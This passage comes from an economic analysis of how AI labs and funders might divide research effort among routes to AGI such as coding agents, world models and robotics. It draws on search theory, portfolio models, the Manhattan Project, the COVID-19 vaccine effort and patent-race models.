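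With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype therefore lowers the expected cost by 2 million, not counting the time it saves.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of having the Air Force build one prototype, and build the next only if the first turned out badly. The last column below adds Nelson's figure for the cost of delay, $1 million for each month of development.

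| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest plan but also the slowest. It is better than building two at once only if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. The case for a parallel hedge therefore depends heavily on the value of finishing early.

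Running some projects in parallel and others in sequence often works better than running them all at once or one at a time. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest schedule over six periods is to start 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, stopping as soon as one succeeds. The case for running projects one at a time is stronger if researchers learn from failed projects, and weaker if projects running side by side can borrow from each other.

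### Weitzman's rule

When someone tries options one at a time, the order matters. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models each option as a closed box with an unknown reward. Opening a box costs money and takes time, and the searcher can keep only the best reward found.

Weitzman gives every box a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward at which a searcher who already has it would do equally well by stopping or by paying to open the box. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

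His example has two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and with interest at 10% per period it is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega.

Yet the searcher should start with omega. Its reservation price solves

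z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z) / 1.1²,

which gives about 58.0. The same calculation for alpha gives about 55.8. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 overall, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega fails, alpha is still available, so it makes no difference how badly omega fails. If omega succeeds, the search is over and the searcher never has to pay for alpha.

When every option leads to the same prize R and delay doesn't matter, an option that costs c and succeeds with probability p has a reservation price of R − c/p, and the option with the highest reservation price should be tried first. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a large coding-agent program costs 6 and has a 60% chance of success, and a small world-model project costs 1 and has a 20% chance. Their reservation prices are 90 and 95, so the world-model project should go first because it costs less relative to its chance of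 success.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends on assuming that the searcher can't open two boxes at once or abandon one halfway, and that one box can't contain information about another. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extended the rule to a large class of cases in which the searcher learns along the way. Weitzman guessed that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a box whose contents reveal something about the others. That favors starting with coding agents, since their success would change the odds for every other kind of research.

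The rule also fails if the searcher has time for only one box. Alpha is then the right choice, because omega will probably fail and the searcher can't try another box.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Neither model shows how to divide money between routes that run at the same time. Suppose there are two routes and at most one of them can lead to AGI. Route A is viable with probability 0.6, route B with probability 0.2, and there is a 0.2 chance that neither is. If a route is viable, spending x units on it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/3). The budget is 10 units. (Success here only means reaching AGI. Whether a broader portfolio makes the result safer is a separate question.)

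Putting everything on A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − e^(−10/3)), or 57.9%. If x goes to A and the rest to B, the chance is

0.6(1 − e^(−x/3)) + 0.2(1 − e^(−(10−x)/3)).

The split is best when a little more money would raise the chance of success by the same amount on either route, so 0.6e^(−x/3) = 0.2e^(−(10−x)/3). This gives x = (10 + 3 ln 3)/2, or about 6.6 units for A and 3.4 for B. Taking 3.4 units from A lowers the chance of success by 4.4 percentage points, but spending them on B adds 13.5, which brings the total to 66.9%.

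The best allocation puts the first 3.3 units into A and divides the rest equally. A decision-maker with a budget of 3 therefore shouldn't hedge, while one with a very large budget should split it almost evenly. Dividing all 10 units equally isn't optimal, but it gives 64.9%, which here is still much better than not hedging.

The example is favorable to hedging, however. It assumes diminishing returns, routes that never work for the same reason and no start-up cost.

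### Diminishing returns

Suppose instead that each unit adds the same 10 percentage points to a viable route's chance of success. A unit then always adds 6 points on A and 2 on B, so the whole budget should go to A.

Coding agents already get so much money that diminishing returns seem likely. Based on rough figures for current spending, moving $500 million a year out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing would cut that budget by 1% to 2%. The same money would increase spending on world models and robotics by 6% to 17%.

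Backers of self-improvement reasonably argue that returns could increase for a while if the research loop can sustain itself. Someone who is confident that it can should hedge less.

### Failures with a common cause

A hedge helps only if it can succeed when the main route fails. The next table keeps the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 but changes how the routes are related. If both routes are viable, each can succeed or fail independently.

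| Relation between the routes | Best split | Chance of success | Gain over A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one is viable | 6.6 / 3.4 | 66.9% | 9 points |
| Viability is independent | 7.7 / 2.3 | 60.2% | 2.3 points |
| B is viable only if A is | 10 / 0 | 57.9% | none |

The gain from pursuing both routes falls by three quarters if the routes are merely independent. Someone who sees B as a variation on A gains nothing from pursuing both.

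Of the three routes, LeCun's kind of world model is the best hedge against language models failing, because it doesn't depend on predicting tokens. Many robot models are a weaker hedge because developers build them from pretrained language models, though the added data on physical actions could help if a lack of such data is holding language models back.

No division among the routes protects against a shortage of chips, investment or experienced researchers, since every route needs all three.

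### Minimum scale

Suppose the first 5 units spent on B go entirely to set-up, such as building robots and collecting recordings, and only further spending can produce a success. The best split that includes B then puts about 4.1 units into A and 5.9 into B, which gives a 49.9% chance of success. Putting everything into A gives a 57.9% chance, so the hedge is a mistake. In this example, a hedge is worthwhile only if set-up takes less than about 3.2 units.

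Whether hedging is better depends on the kind of threshold. If B needs at least 5 units but all of them count toward success once it gets them, an even split still gives a 64.9% chance of success and is still the better choice.

World-model research seems to require few resources if a team can start from an existing video model, since V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms are cheap enough for small robotics experiments, but Figure has committed billions of dollars to its approach. A lab that assigned five people to household robots might learn something useful, but it probably wouldn't have a second route to Physical AGI.

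An investor or a government can avoid this problem more easily than a lab can, because it can fund one robotics company at a sensible scale instead of asking every AI lab to run a small robotics team.

### Early results and the freedom to move money

The budget example fixes the split at the start. Suppose instead that spending 1 unit on a route reveals whether it is viable, and that this unit also counts toward success. A decision-maker who tests both routes at once can then put the remaining 8 units into the viable one, for a total of 9. The chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−9/3)), or 76.0%, close to the 80% chance that either route is viable.

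Testing A first and turning to B only if A fails has a slightly higher chance of success, 76.9%, because it never spends a unit on B when A is viable. However, it takes longer. With either approach, being able to move the money raises the chance of success by about as much as hedging did.

If the test uses 4 units of the budget per route, testing both at once gives only 69.2%. Early results are therefore useful only if they arrive while most of the budget is left. Coding agents produce such results soonest, world models come next because researchers can test them on recorded video, and robotics is slowest.

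None of these results shows directly whether a route leads to AGI. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of actual development projects, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) list hedging, better information and keeping options open as reasons for a parallel strategy. Information is valuable only if it can change a decision, so a lab that funds world models should decide beforehand what result would make it stop. This is harder because the term "world model" is vague.

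### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is probably the best-known parallel research program. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. A committee reviewed four ways of producing these materials in May 1942, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). The committee couldn't pick a front-runner, so it recommended pushing all four toward production as fast as possible.

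The costs below run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Method | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25 plant) | $512 million | partly enriched uranium for Y-12 |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12 plant) | $478 million | further enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Plutonium reactors and separation (Hanford) | $390 million | plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb |
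| Thermal diffusion (S-50 plant), added in 1944 | $16 million | slightly enriched uranium as feed |
| Centrifuges | not listed separately | none, as the project dropped them in November 1942 |

The Manhattan Project spent about 80% of its budget on plants for producing bomb material, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). It even hedged within one method, spending another $27 million on heavy water in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors. It never needed the heavy water on a large scale.

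In the fall of 1942, one of the Manhattan Project's committees considered backing only electromagnetic separation, but the chemist James Conant talked it out of this. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, later suffered from leaking tanks and short circuits, and its output fell well below expectations. Gaseous diffusion was in trouble too, because nobody could make a good enough barrier for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, eventually combined the competing methods into a single process, in which one plant's partly enriched uranium became the raw material for another.

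If the Manhattan Project had pursued only plutonium, it would have been in serious danger of failing a year before the end of the war. In late 1942, the chemical company DuPont thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. In July 1944, the project also had to abandon its simpler design for a plutonium bomb, which would have gone off too early. The only remaining method, implosion, had begun as a low-priority sideline and still seemed unlikely to work. With hindsight, plutonium looks like the bargain, since Hanford produced the plutonium for two of the three devices exploded in 1945 for about a fifth of the total cost.

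This is good evidence that experts can rank routes badly. Scherer notes that the perceived ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. It is weaker evidence for hedging on a fixed budget, because the project had plenty of money but too little time. Scherer reports that in May 1942 officials expected each method to cost about $100 million, and K-25 cost five times that. Nelson recommended running methods in parallel at the cheap stage. Groves skipped most of the pilot plants, so the project ran its methods in parallel at the expensive stage, which only the extreme harm from delay could justify.

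### The COVID-19 vaccine portfolio

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine program, began in May 2020. Its leaders planned to back two vaccines on each of four technologies, according to an article of theirs quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. They ended up supporting six, and HSToday put the cost at more than $10 billion. Much of the money bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and 1619 Education notes that hundreds of millions of doses might have been thrown away.

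GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that by the end of January 2021, five of the six vaccines had reached the last stage of trials and regulators had authorized two. Developing an ordinary vaccine can take ten years or longer. The two authorized vaccines, from Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, were about 95% effective and used messenger RNA, a technology that had never before produced an authorized vaccine. A program that had backed only the most established technology would have missed both of these early successes.

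The conditions for a hedge were unusually good because trials gave a clear answer within months and each month of delay meant many more deaths. Even so, the vaccines shared some risks. GAO found that companies were short of factory space, trained staff and certain chemicals, and officials drew up a list of critical supplies that all six vaccines needed. Using different technologies protected the program if a vaccine didn't work, but not if materials ran short. AI developers have a similar weakness because they depend on the same chips.

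### Hedging against a rival

A lab can fail because its main route doesn't lead to AGI, or because the route works but another lab reaches AGI first. The lab may need a different hedge for each risk.

Suppose that if route A is viable, a rival has a 50% chance of winning on it whatever the lab does, and that second place is worth nothing. This halves A's value to the lab, as if its probability of being viable were 0.3 instead of 0.6. The best split between A and B then moves from 6.6 and 3.4 to about 5.6 and 4.4, even though B is no more likely to work than before.

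But the lab may improve its odds on A by going faster. If it spends at a steady rate and moves a third of the money to B, A will take about one and a half times as long to succeed on average, assuming it is viable. In a close race, that delay could lower the lab's chance of winning by more than the hedge raises it. The lab would then be like Weitzman's searcher who has time to open only one box and should choose the one that is better on its own.

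The Manhattan Project avoided this trade-off because it could pay for a second method without slowing the first. Its leaders feared that Germany was ahead, and Groves considered time more valuable than money. The largest AI companies may also have enough money to add a second route without slowing the first, but researchers and chips are too scarce for that. Startups usually lack the money as well. When several labs all reason this way, each lab's best choice also depends on what the others choose.

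A hedge against a rival also has to keep its value after the rival wins. If another company's AI could write better robot software within months, a lab's own robot software would be worth little, but its factories, working robots and recordings might still be valuable. A government that only wants someone to succeed can ignore much of this and hedge against technical failure alone.

### Would it be cheaper to wait?

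Someone who expects coding agents to automate research soon can object that hedging is premature. If agents will later do five years of robotics work in six months, it would be cheaper to put everything into agents now and start on the other routes afterward. Scherer's figures show that trying options one after another can save money.

The time lost depends on what kind of work remains. Suppose robotics needs ten years of work at today's pace, and half of it is physical work that agents can't speed up. After five years, self-improvement either succeeds and makes the other half ten times faster, or it fails. The table shows how many years from today it would take to get useful robots.

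| Plan for the first five years | If self-improvement succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10.5 years | 15 years |
| Work on both halves equally | 7.8 years | 10 years |
| Do the physical half first | 5.5 years | 10 years |

Waiting is the slowest plan in both cases. The best plan is to start now on work that agents won't be able to speed up later, such as recording demonstrations, building robots and setting up places to test them. AlphaFold had a similar head start because it learned from protein structures that researchers had already collected.

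The calculation assumes that people can do the physical work before they have the software, but they may collect the wrong data or record it with robot hands that soon become obsolete. A more efficient learning method could also make much of today's data collection unnecessary.

The objection is stronger for world models, because little of the work is physical. Suppose successful self-improvement would make all ten years of work go ten times faster. Starting now rather than in five years would then save only six months if self-improvement succeeded, and five years if it failed. At a 60% chance of success, the expected saving is 2.3 years. At 95%, it is about nine months, which may not justify five years of spending.

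Delaying work on world models makes sense only if we are nearly certain that coding agents will soon automate research. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo suggests that the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Even someone that confident has a reason to start the slow physical work of robotics now.

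## Does competition spread research effort or bunch it on one route?

A single decision-maker judges an extra unit of effort by how much it adds to the chance that some route succeeds, while a lab in a race judges it by how much it adds to the lab's own chance of winning. These amounts can differ even if every lab agrees about how promising each route is.

### A game with eight labs

Suppose eight equal labs each choose one of two routes, and at most one route can lead to AGI. Route A is viable with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.2. A lab on a viable route succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If several labs succeed, each is equally likely to take the whole prize.

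With n labs on A, the chance that at least one lab succeeds is

0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.2(1 − 0.5^(8−n)).

The n labs on A have equal chances, so each wins with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n. The same reasoning applies to B.

If all eight labs start on A, each has a 7.5% chance of winning. A lab that moved to B alone would have a 10% chance, so one of them moves. The seven labs still on A now have an 8.5% chance each, while a second lab on B would have only 7.5%, so no other lab moves. The labs settle with seven on A and one on B, and the chance that one of them succeeds is 69.5%.

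A split of 5 and 3 would raise that chance to 75.6%. The seventh lab on A adds only 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance, because six others are already trying the same route. If it moved to B, it would be the second lab there and add 5 points. It stays on A because it counts its whole 8.5% share of the prize, although about 8 points of that would otherwise go to the other six labs.

Competition does spread the labs to some extent. If every successful lab received a full prize, each lab would have a 30% chance of winning one on route A and a 10% chance on route B, whatever the others did, so all eight would choose A.

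| Who decides | Labs on A / B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab, with a full prize for every success | 8 / 0 | 59.8% |
| Eight labs competing for one prize | 7 / 1 | 69.5% |
| Two companies with four labs each, competing for one prize | 6 / 2 | 74.1% |
| One decision-maker | 5 / 3 | 75.6% |

Larger companies spread their labs more across routes because another lab on a crowded route would compete for the prize with the labs they already have there.

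### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, found the same bias in a more general model of two competing firms. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, whichever firm produces it, but the winning firm takes the whole reward. When a firm moves to a less similar project, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the firm fails. The firm gains nothing from this benefit to society, so it chooses a project too similar to its rival's.

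This result depends on unusual projects costing more or being less likely to work. Otherwise, Dasgupta and Maskin explain, firms and society would both want the projects to be as different as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also found no conflict over similarity, because neither firms nor society had any preference for it as such. Likewise, in the eight-lab game, if both routes have a 0.4 chance of being viable, the labs divide 4 and 4, which is also the best split.

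*The road not taken* models firms choosing among approaches that are equally likely to work, but some of which cost less to develop. In this model, stronger competition increases the variety of projects, because the cheap approaches attract the most rivals and a firm then has a reason to pay more for one that fewer others will try. Whether competition concentrates AI research on one route therefore depends partly on whether labs see one as a clear favorite.

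Rivals may also take too much risk. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, one firm's project will produce a result worth between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose the same range or a riskier one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. If the results are independent, the riskier project raises the expected value of the better result by about 0.22. But it raises the rival's expected reward by about 0.28, because part of that gain comes from the first firm's winnings. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, the rival would choose it and society would be worse off.

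Risk and variety are therefore separate matters. Eight labs could all make daring bets on coding agents and still leave the other routes empty.

### Popular problems and quick ones

Dasgupta and Maskin compare different approaches to one problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, instead ask how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among several problems. In their simplest example, two researchers face one problem worth 3 and another worth 1. In each period, one researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2.

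Over two periods, the expected total value is about 2.55 if one researcher starts on each problem and 2.50 if both start on the valuable one. But if one researcher is already on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the smaller one, so both start on the valuable problem. A single decision-maker would have less reason to hurry, since the valuable problem would still be there in the second period if nobody had solved it.

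In a larger version of the model in which researchers never move to a second problem, the best division of effort is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. Stronger patents wouldn't help, because researchers already receive the full value of what they solve. The loss arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem, so nobody can limit how many people work on it.

Assuming a fixed number of researchers is fairly realistic for AI, since experts take years to train. The crowding result also requires returns to diminish in a particular way. If every doubling of the researchers on a problem raised the chance of a solution by the same proportion, competition would divide them correctly.

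Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found two distortions in how firms choose projects. Firms race toward easy projects of lower value, but they also take on difficult ones when these let them keep more of the value they create. Patents and prizes may not correct either distortion, because the right reward depends on what else the firm could have invented.

A later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022), shows how the first distortion grows with the number of competitors. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, and inventing either one halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, and inventing the drug first gives 11. With very many firms, both inventions arrive quickly, so society should want the vaccine first.

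A firm in a crowded race has little chance of making the second invention, so it cares mainly about the first. Suppose the drug is twice as easy to invent as the vaccine. A unit of effort then earns 2 × 6 = 12 on the drug for every 10 on the vaccine, so the firms choose the drug.

Bryan and colleagues estimated that the best allocation would have had 74% more firms working on COVID-19 vaccines in the first half of 2020. Only a small part of that gap would have remained if firms had earned the full social value of their inventions, so racing contributed much less to the shortage than the difficulty of profiting from a vaccine did.

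Coding agents resemble the drug in that they produce measurable results and revenue quickly. But the comparison holds only if they are also the less valuable project. If they can supply what the other routes would have produced, as their backers expect, racing to build them does no harm of this kind.

### Research that pays off later

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) gives another reason why a market may neglect some routes. For decades, carmakers put nearly all their research into gasoline vehicles, although many people expected alternatives to have a large market one day. A company that improved electric cars early risked having someone else improve on its work before customers wanted electric cars.

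In a two-period example, a scientist divides their time between a technology in use now and one that may replace it next period. Suppose the chance of an improvement rises with the square root of the time spent, the replacement has a 50% chance of happening, and each improvement raises quality by 20%. Suppose also that someone else has a 50% chance of improving on the scientist's work before the second period, which would leave the scientist with no further income from it. The scientist then spends about 4% of their time on the future technology, while the best share for society would be 11%. If someone else is certain to improve on the work, the scientist spends no time on the future technology.

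The result depends on inventors earning nothing from later work that builds on theirs. AI developers are in a similar position when they publish a method or their researchers take it to another company. A lab has less reason to start work on world models if it expects automated researchers to surpass that work within three years, even if those researchers would build on what the lab had learned.

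Acemoglu's partial remedy is a more varied group of researchers. Some people are unusually good at a neglected subject, are more optimistic about it or simply prefer it, so they work on it for less expected profit. In the eight-lab game, suppose two lab heads have the probabilities backward and think B is viable with probability 0.6 and A with 0.2. Both choose B, the other six stay on A, and the chance that someone succeeds rises from 69.5% to 74.1%.

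LeCun may be playing this part in AI. His company could improve the field's portfolio of research even if he is wrong about language models.

### How credit divides scientists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher begins with a community of chemists who want only to learn the true structure of an important molecule. X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guessing and building models, so every chemist uses X-rays. If only model building can work, none of them finds the answer.

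Chemists in a neighboring country care only about winning a prize. Once too many of them use X-rays, some can improve their chances of winning by building models instead, so this selfish community divides its effort better than the high-minded one does. The eight-lab game uses the same rule for sharing the prize.

Kitcher also derives the best division. If n of N workers on a method with potential p succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), the better method should get

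n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

In the eight-lab game, k is ln 2 and the formula gives 4.8 labs on A, which rounds to 5. When a few workers can realize most of a method's potential, prize seekers instead divide roughly in proportion to the methods' chances, which here would put 6 labs on A and 2 on B. The actual split, 7 and 1, is more lopsided because one or two labs cannot realize most of B's potential.

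Prize seeking can fail completely to spread effort if a method needs many workers at once. If B has no chance of success until at least two labs work on it, a lab that moves there alone gets nothing. If two move together, each has a 7.5% chance of winning on B but could get 8.5% by returning to A, so all eight end up on A. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. A company that owned two of the eight labs would have a 15.0% chance of winning with both on B and 14.9% with both on A, so it would slightly prefer B.

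Household robots probably need this kind of concentrated effort, which a company like Figure or Google DeepMind can decide to pay for all at once.

Science usually gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that this rule divides researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. In the eight-lab game, a single prize divides the labs better than a prize for every success, which partly supports his argument. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) later examined how the rule can fail, including through herding.

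Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave. Kitcher's model makes the strong assumption that every scientist knows how likely each method is to succeed with any given number of workers. Kitcher defends this as an idealization of the rough judgments scientists already make. But AI experts disagree enormously about whether world models are necessary, and outsiders often can't tell how many people a lab has assigned to a route.

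Secrecy also wastes research effort. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that a company gains when its rivals pursue dead ends, so it keeps quiet about the ones it finds. If three labs each spend $50 million discovering that the same training method fails, $100 million of the total goes to learning what one lab could have told the other two. A lab may also stay on a crowded route longer because it doesn't know how many rivals have already failed there.

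### Do laggards choose different routes?

The discussion so far has assumed that every lab starts from the same position. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the firm that is behind in a research race takes risks and the leader plays safe, as sports teams often do near the end of a game.

Suppose the leader has 10 points and the laggard 8, with one round left. A safe project adds 2 points. A risky one adds 5 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. If both choose the safe project, the laggard loses 12 to 10. The risky project adds only 1.5 points on average, but it gives the laggard a 30% chance of winning 13 to 12.

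Other models give similar results. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson find that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that the follower in a two-firm race is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average.

The leader may be able to protect itself by copying the laggard. If both take the same risky project, and it works for both or for neither, the leader stays 2 points ahead. The laggard therefore wants a project that is different as well as risky. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that a laggard will accept a slightly less promising path to avoid moving in step with the leader, so it tends to fall further behind. Cabral compares the contest to a two-boat sailing race in which the leader copies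 the other boat's course.

The result applies only to two players and to paths that are almost equally promising. If one path is much better, both players take it. Cabral notes that the best strategy is much more complicated with more than two players.

The new world-model companies resemble the trailing competitors in these models, but LeCun's beliefs are enough to explain AMI Labs' choice of approach. When the company started, it had no realistic chance of matching OpenAI or Anthropic in language models, and it chose a very different approach that could make theirs obsolete. However, the competitors in the models would take the favored path if they weren't behind, whereas LeCun had argued against relying on language models for years before he founded the company.

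A startup with AMI Labs' budget might also choose world models because it can afford them, whatever its position in the race. The company's funding would pay for only a week or two of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined research computing. Louis Castricato's move from language models to Overworld looks more like a response to crowding.

A clearer test would be an established language-model developer that changed direction after falling behind. Meta is a possible case, because it developed V-JEPA 2 while also building language models. But LeCun left to build a company around the V-JEPA 2 approach, so Meta is not a clear example.

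The leaders' behavior is mixed too. Google DeepMind works on all three routes, as a leader might to cover its rivals' moves. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on self-improvement. They may consider the other routes much less promising, in which case Cabral's argument for copying doesn't apply, or they may expect to catch up quickly if another route starts to work.

### Lock-in

In the eight-lab game, each lab that joins a route makes it less attractive to the others. But a popular route can also become more attractive, because the labs on it develop better tools, train more specialists and learn from one another.

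The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how such increasing returns can lock people into one technology. Suppose labs choose between two routes one after another, in random order. Half of them prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by 5 points, and each lab that joins a route makes it worth 1 point more to later labs. At first, each lab follows its own preference. Once A happens to be at least 6 labs ahead, even the labs that prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. The early choices then decide the outcome, regardless of which route would have been better in the end.

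Better tools on one route can also change the eight-lab game. Suppose labs on B succeed only a quarter of the time when B is viable, because the tools there are worse. A lone lab on B then has a 5% chance of winning, compared with 7.5% if it joins the other seven on A, so all eight choose A. The best division is now 4 and 4, because B needs more labs to make up for its worse tools. The chance that someone succeeds is 59.8% under competition and 69.9% under the best division.

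Hardware can have the same effect. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software. Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep neural networks by the late 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after graphics chips designed for video games made them fast to train. A different approach might have won if the chips had suited it better.

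Today's hardware does not clearly favor language models over world models or robotics, since developers on all three routes buy Nvidia's chips. The hardware lottery is a greater concern for approaches that abandon large neural networks, because a lab that tried one would give up most of the existing chips and software.

Coding agents could create a new form of lock-in. They have much more knowledge about transformers than about newer designs, so they may speed up familiar research the most. The evidence that research agents produce a narrower range of ideas than people do also suggests a risk of lock-in. But agents also make it easier to write software for an unusual method, which would help neglected routes. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

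### What public data can test

| Prediction | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competing labs put most effort into one favorite and some into others | broad spending estimates favor self-improvement | consistent, but so is a good portfolio |
| The neglected routes get too little effort | nobody knows each route's chance of success | untestable |
| Commercial competition narrows research | company papers cover fewer topics, but so do those of some elite universities | partly consistent |
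| Laggards choose riskier or different routes | new world-model companies do, but beliefs and budgets also explain this | unclear |
| More competitors push labs toward quicker projects | labs don't publish lists of the projects they considered | untestable |
| Rivals repeat one another's failures | labs keep most failed experiments secret | untestable |

The spending estimates don't show whether labs are bunching. The broad estimate, in which self-improvement gets 3 to 17 times as much as the other two routes combined, includes the competing labs' ratio of 7 to 1. The stricter estimate, 0.7 to 4 times as much, includes the single decision-maker's ratio of 5 to 3. Even an exact ratio wouldn't be enough, because the best division depends on how likely each route is to work.

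Venture funding for humanoids and general robot models grew about twentyfold from 2023 to 2025, while language-model companies were also raising record amounts. This counts against a complete lock-in to language models, because investors were still funding another route. The rise in funding doesn't show whether they did so because language models had become crowded, as Kitcher's model predicts, or because robots had started to work better.

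## How does competition across routes change the pace of progress and the time for safety work?

Competition among labs affects which routes they take and how soon one of them reaches AGI. Economists study this with patent-race models, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed takes the whole reward.

### Patent races

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms that each pay a sum at the start for a constant chance h of success per year. As in the earliest-arrival calculation for the three routes, independent chances add up, so the mean wait for the first success is 1/(nh). If h is 0.1, the mean wait is 10 years with one firm and two years with five.

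In Loury's model, new rivals also lead each firm to spend less, because it is less likely to win. The first success still comes sooner because there are more firms. Even so, each firm spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances.

In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation, also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays part of its cost at the start and the rest yearly until somebody wins, instead of paying everything at the start. Extra rivals shorten the race, so raising the yearly budget adds less to a firm's total cost, and each firm spends more per year as rivals enter.

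The table shows results from both models for a prize worth 100. Quadrupling a lab's spending doubles its chance of success, the interest rate is zero, and two labs take five years on average in either model.

| Labs | Each pays once (Loury) | Mean wait | Each pays per year (Lee and Wilde) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 5.0 years | 3.3 | 5.0 years |
| 4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years | 5.5 | 1.9 years |
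| 8 | 5.5 | 1.9 years | 6.5 | 0.9 years |

AI labs have both kinds of cost. They pay for most of a data center before anyone knows who will win, while they pay salaries year by year. The models differ on whether a new rival makes the other labs spend more, but in both, a new rival makes the first success come sooner.

That result depends on the labs doing different work. Suppose five labs each have a 0.1 chance per year, but half of each lab's chance comes from experiments that all five run and that would succeed or fail together. The shared half counts only once, so the combined chance is 0.05 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.3 and the mean wait is 3.3 years instead of two. If all their work were the same, five labs would take as long as one. This kind of overlap is more likely when labs concentrate on one route.

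The models also let every new firm buy what it needs, whereas AI labs compete for a limited supply of chips. Suppose one lab with all the chips would have a 0.2 chance per year, and four labs with a quarter each would have 0.1. The single lab takes five years on average. The four labs take 2.5 years if their work is entirely different and 10 if it is identical. Splitting the chips speeds up research only if less than two thirds of the work is duplicated. (A single lab could get some of the same benefit by running four independent teams.)

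### Imitation, secrecy and scarce chips

Competition speeds up research partly by attracting money and partly through spillovers, in which labs learn from research they did not pay for. Spillovers also cross between routes, as when robot developers build on pretrained language models. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although a leading lab can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards.

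Anthropic takes spillovers seriously. It said it removed evidence from METR's assessment because the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's explanation doesn't show how much time a rival would have saved by seeing the evidence.

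Secrecy slows rivals down and makes them repeat one another's failures. It may also reduce safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Publishing everything immediately could slow labs down too. When all labs do this in Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), no lab can get ahead, so none has a competitive reason to hurry. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, so publication may help labs that are behind without removing the prize for leading.

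A chip shortage can slow a lab however hard it competes. The Chinese lab Moonshot has used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. If new US rules cut off that access entirely, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The field as a whole would probably slow less, because other developers could use those chips.

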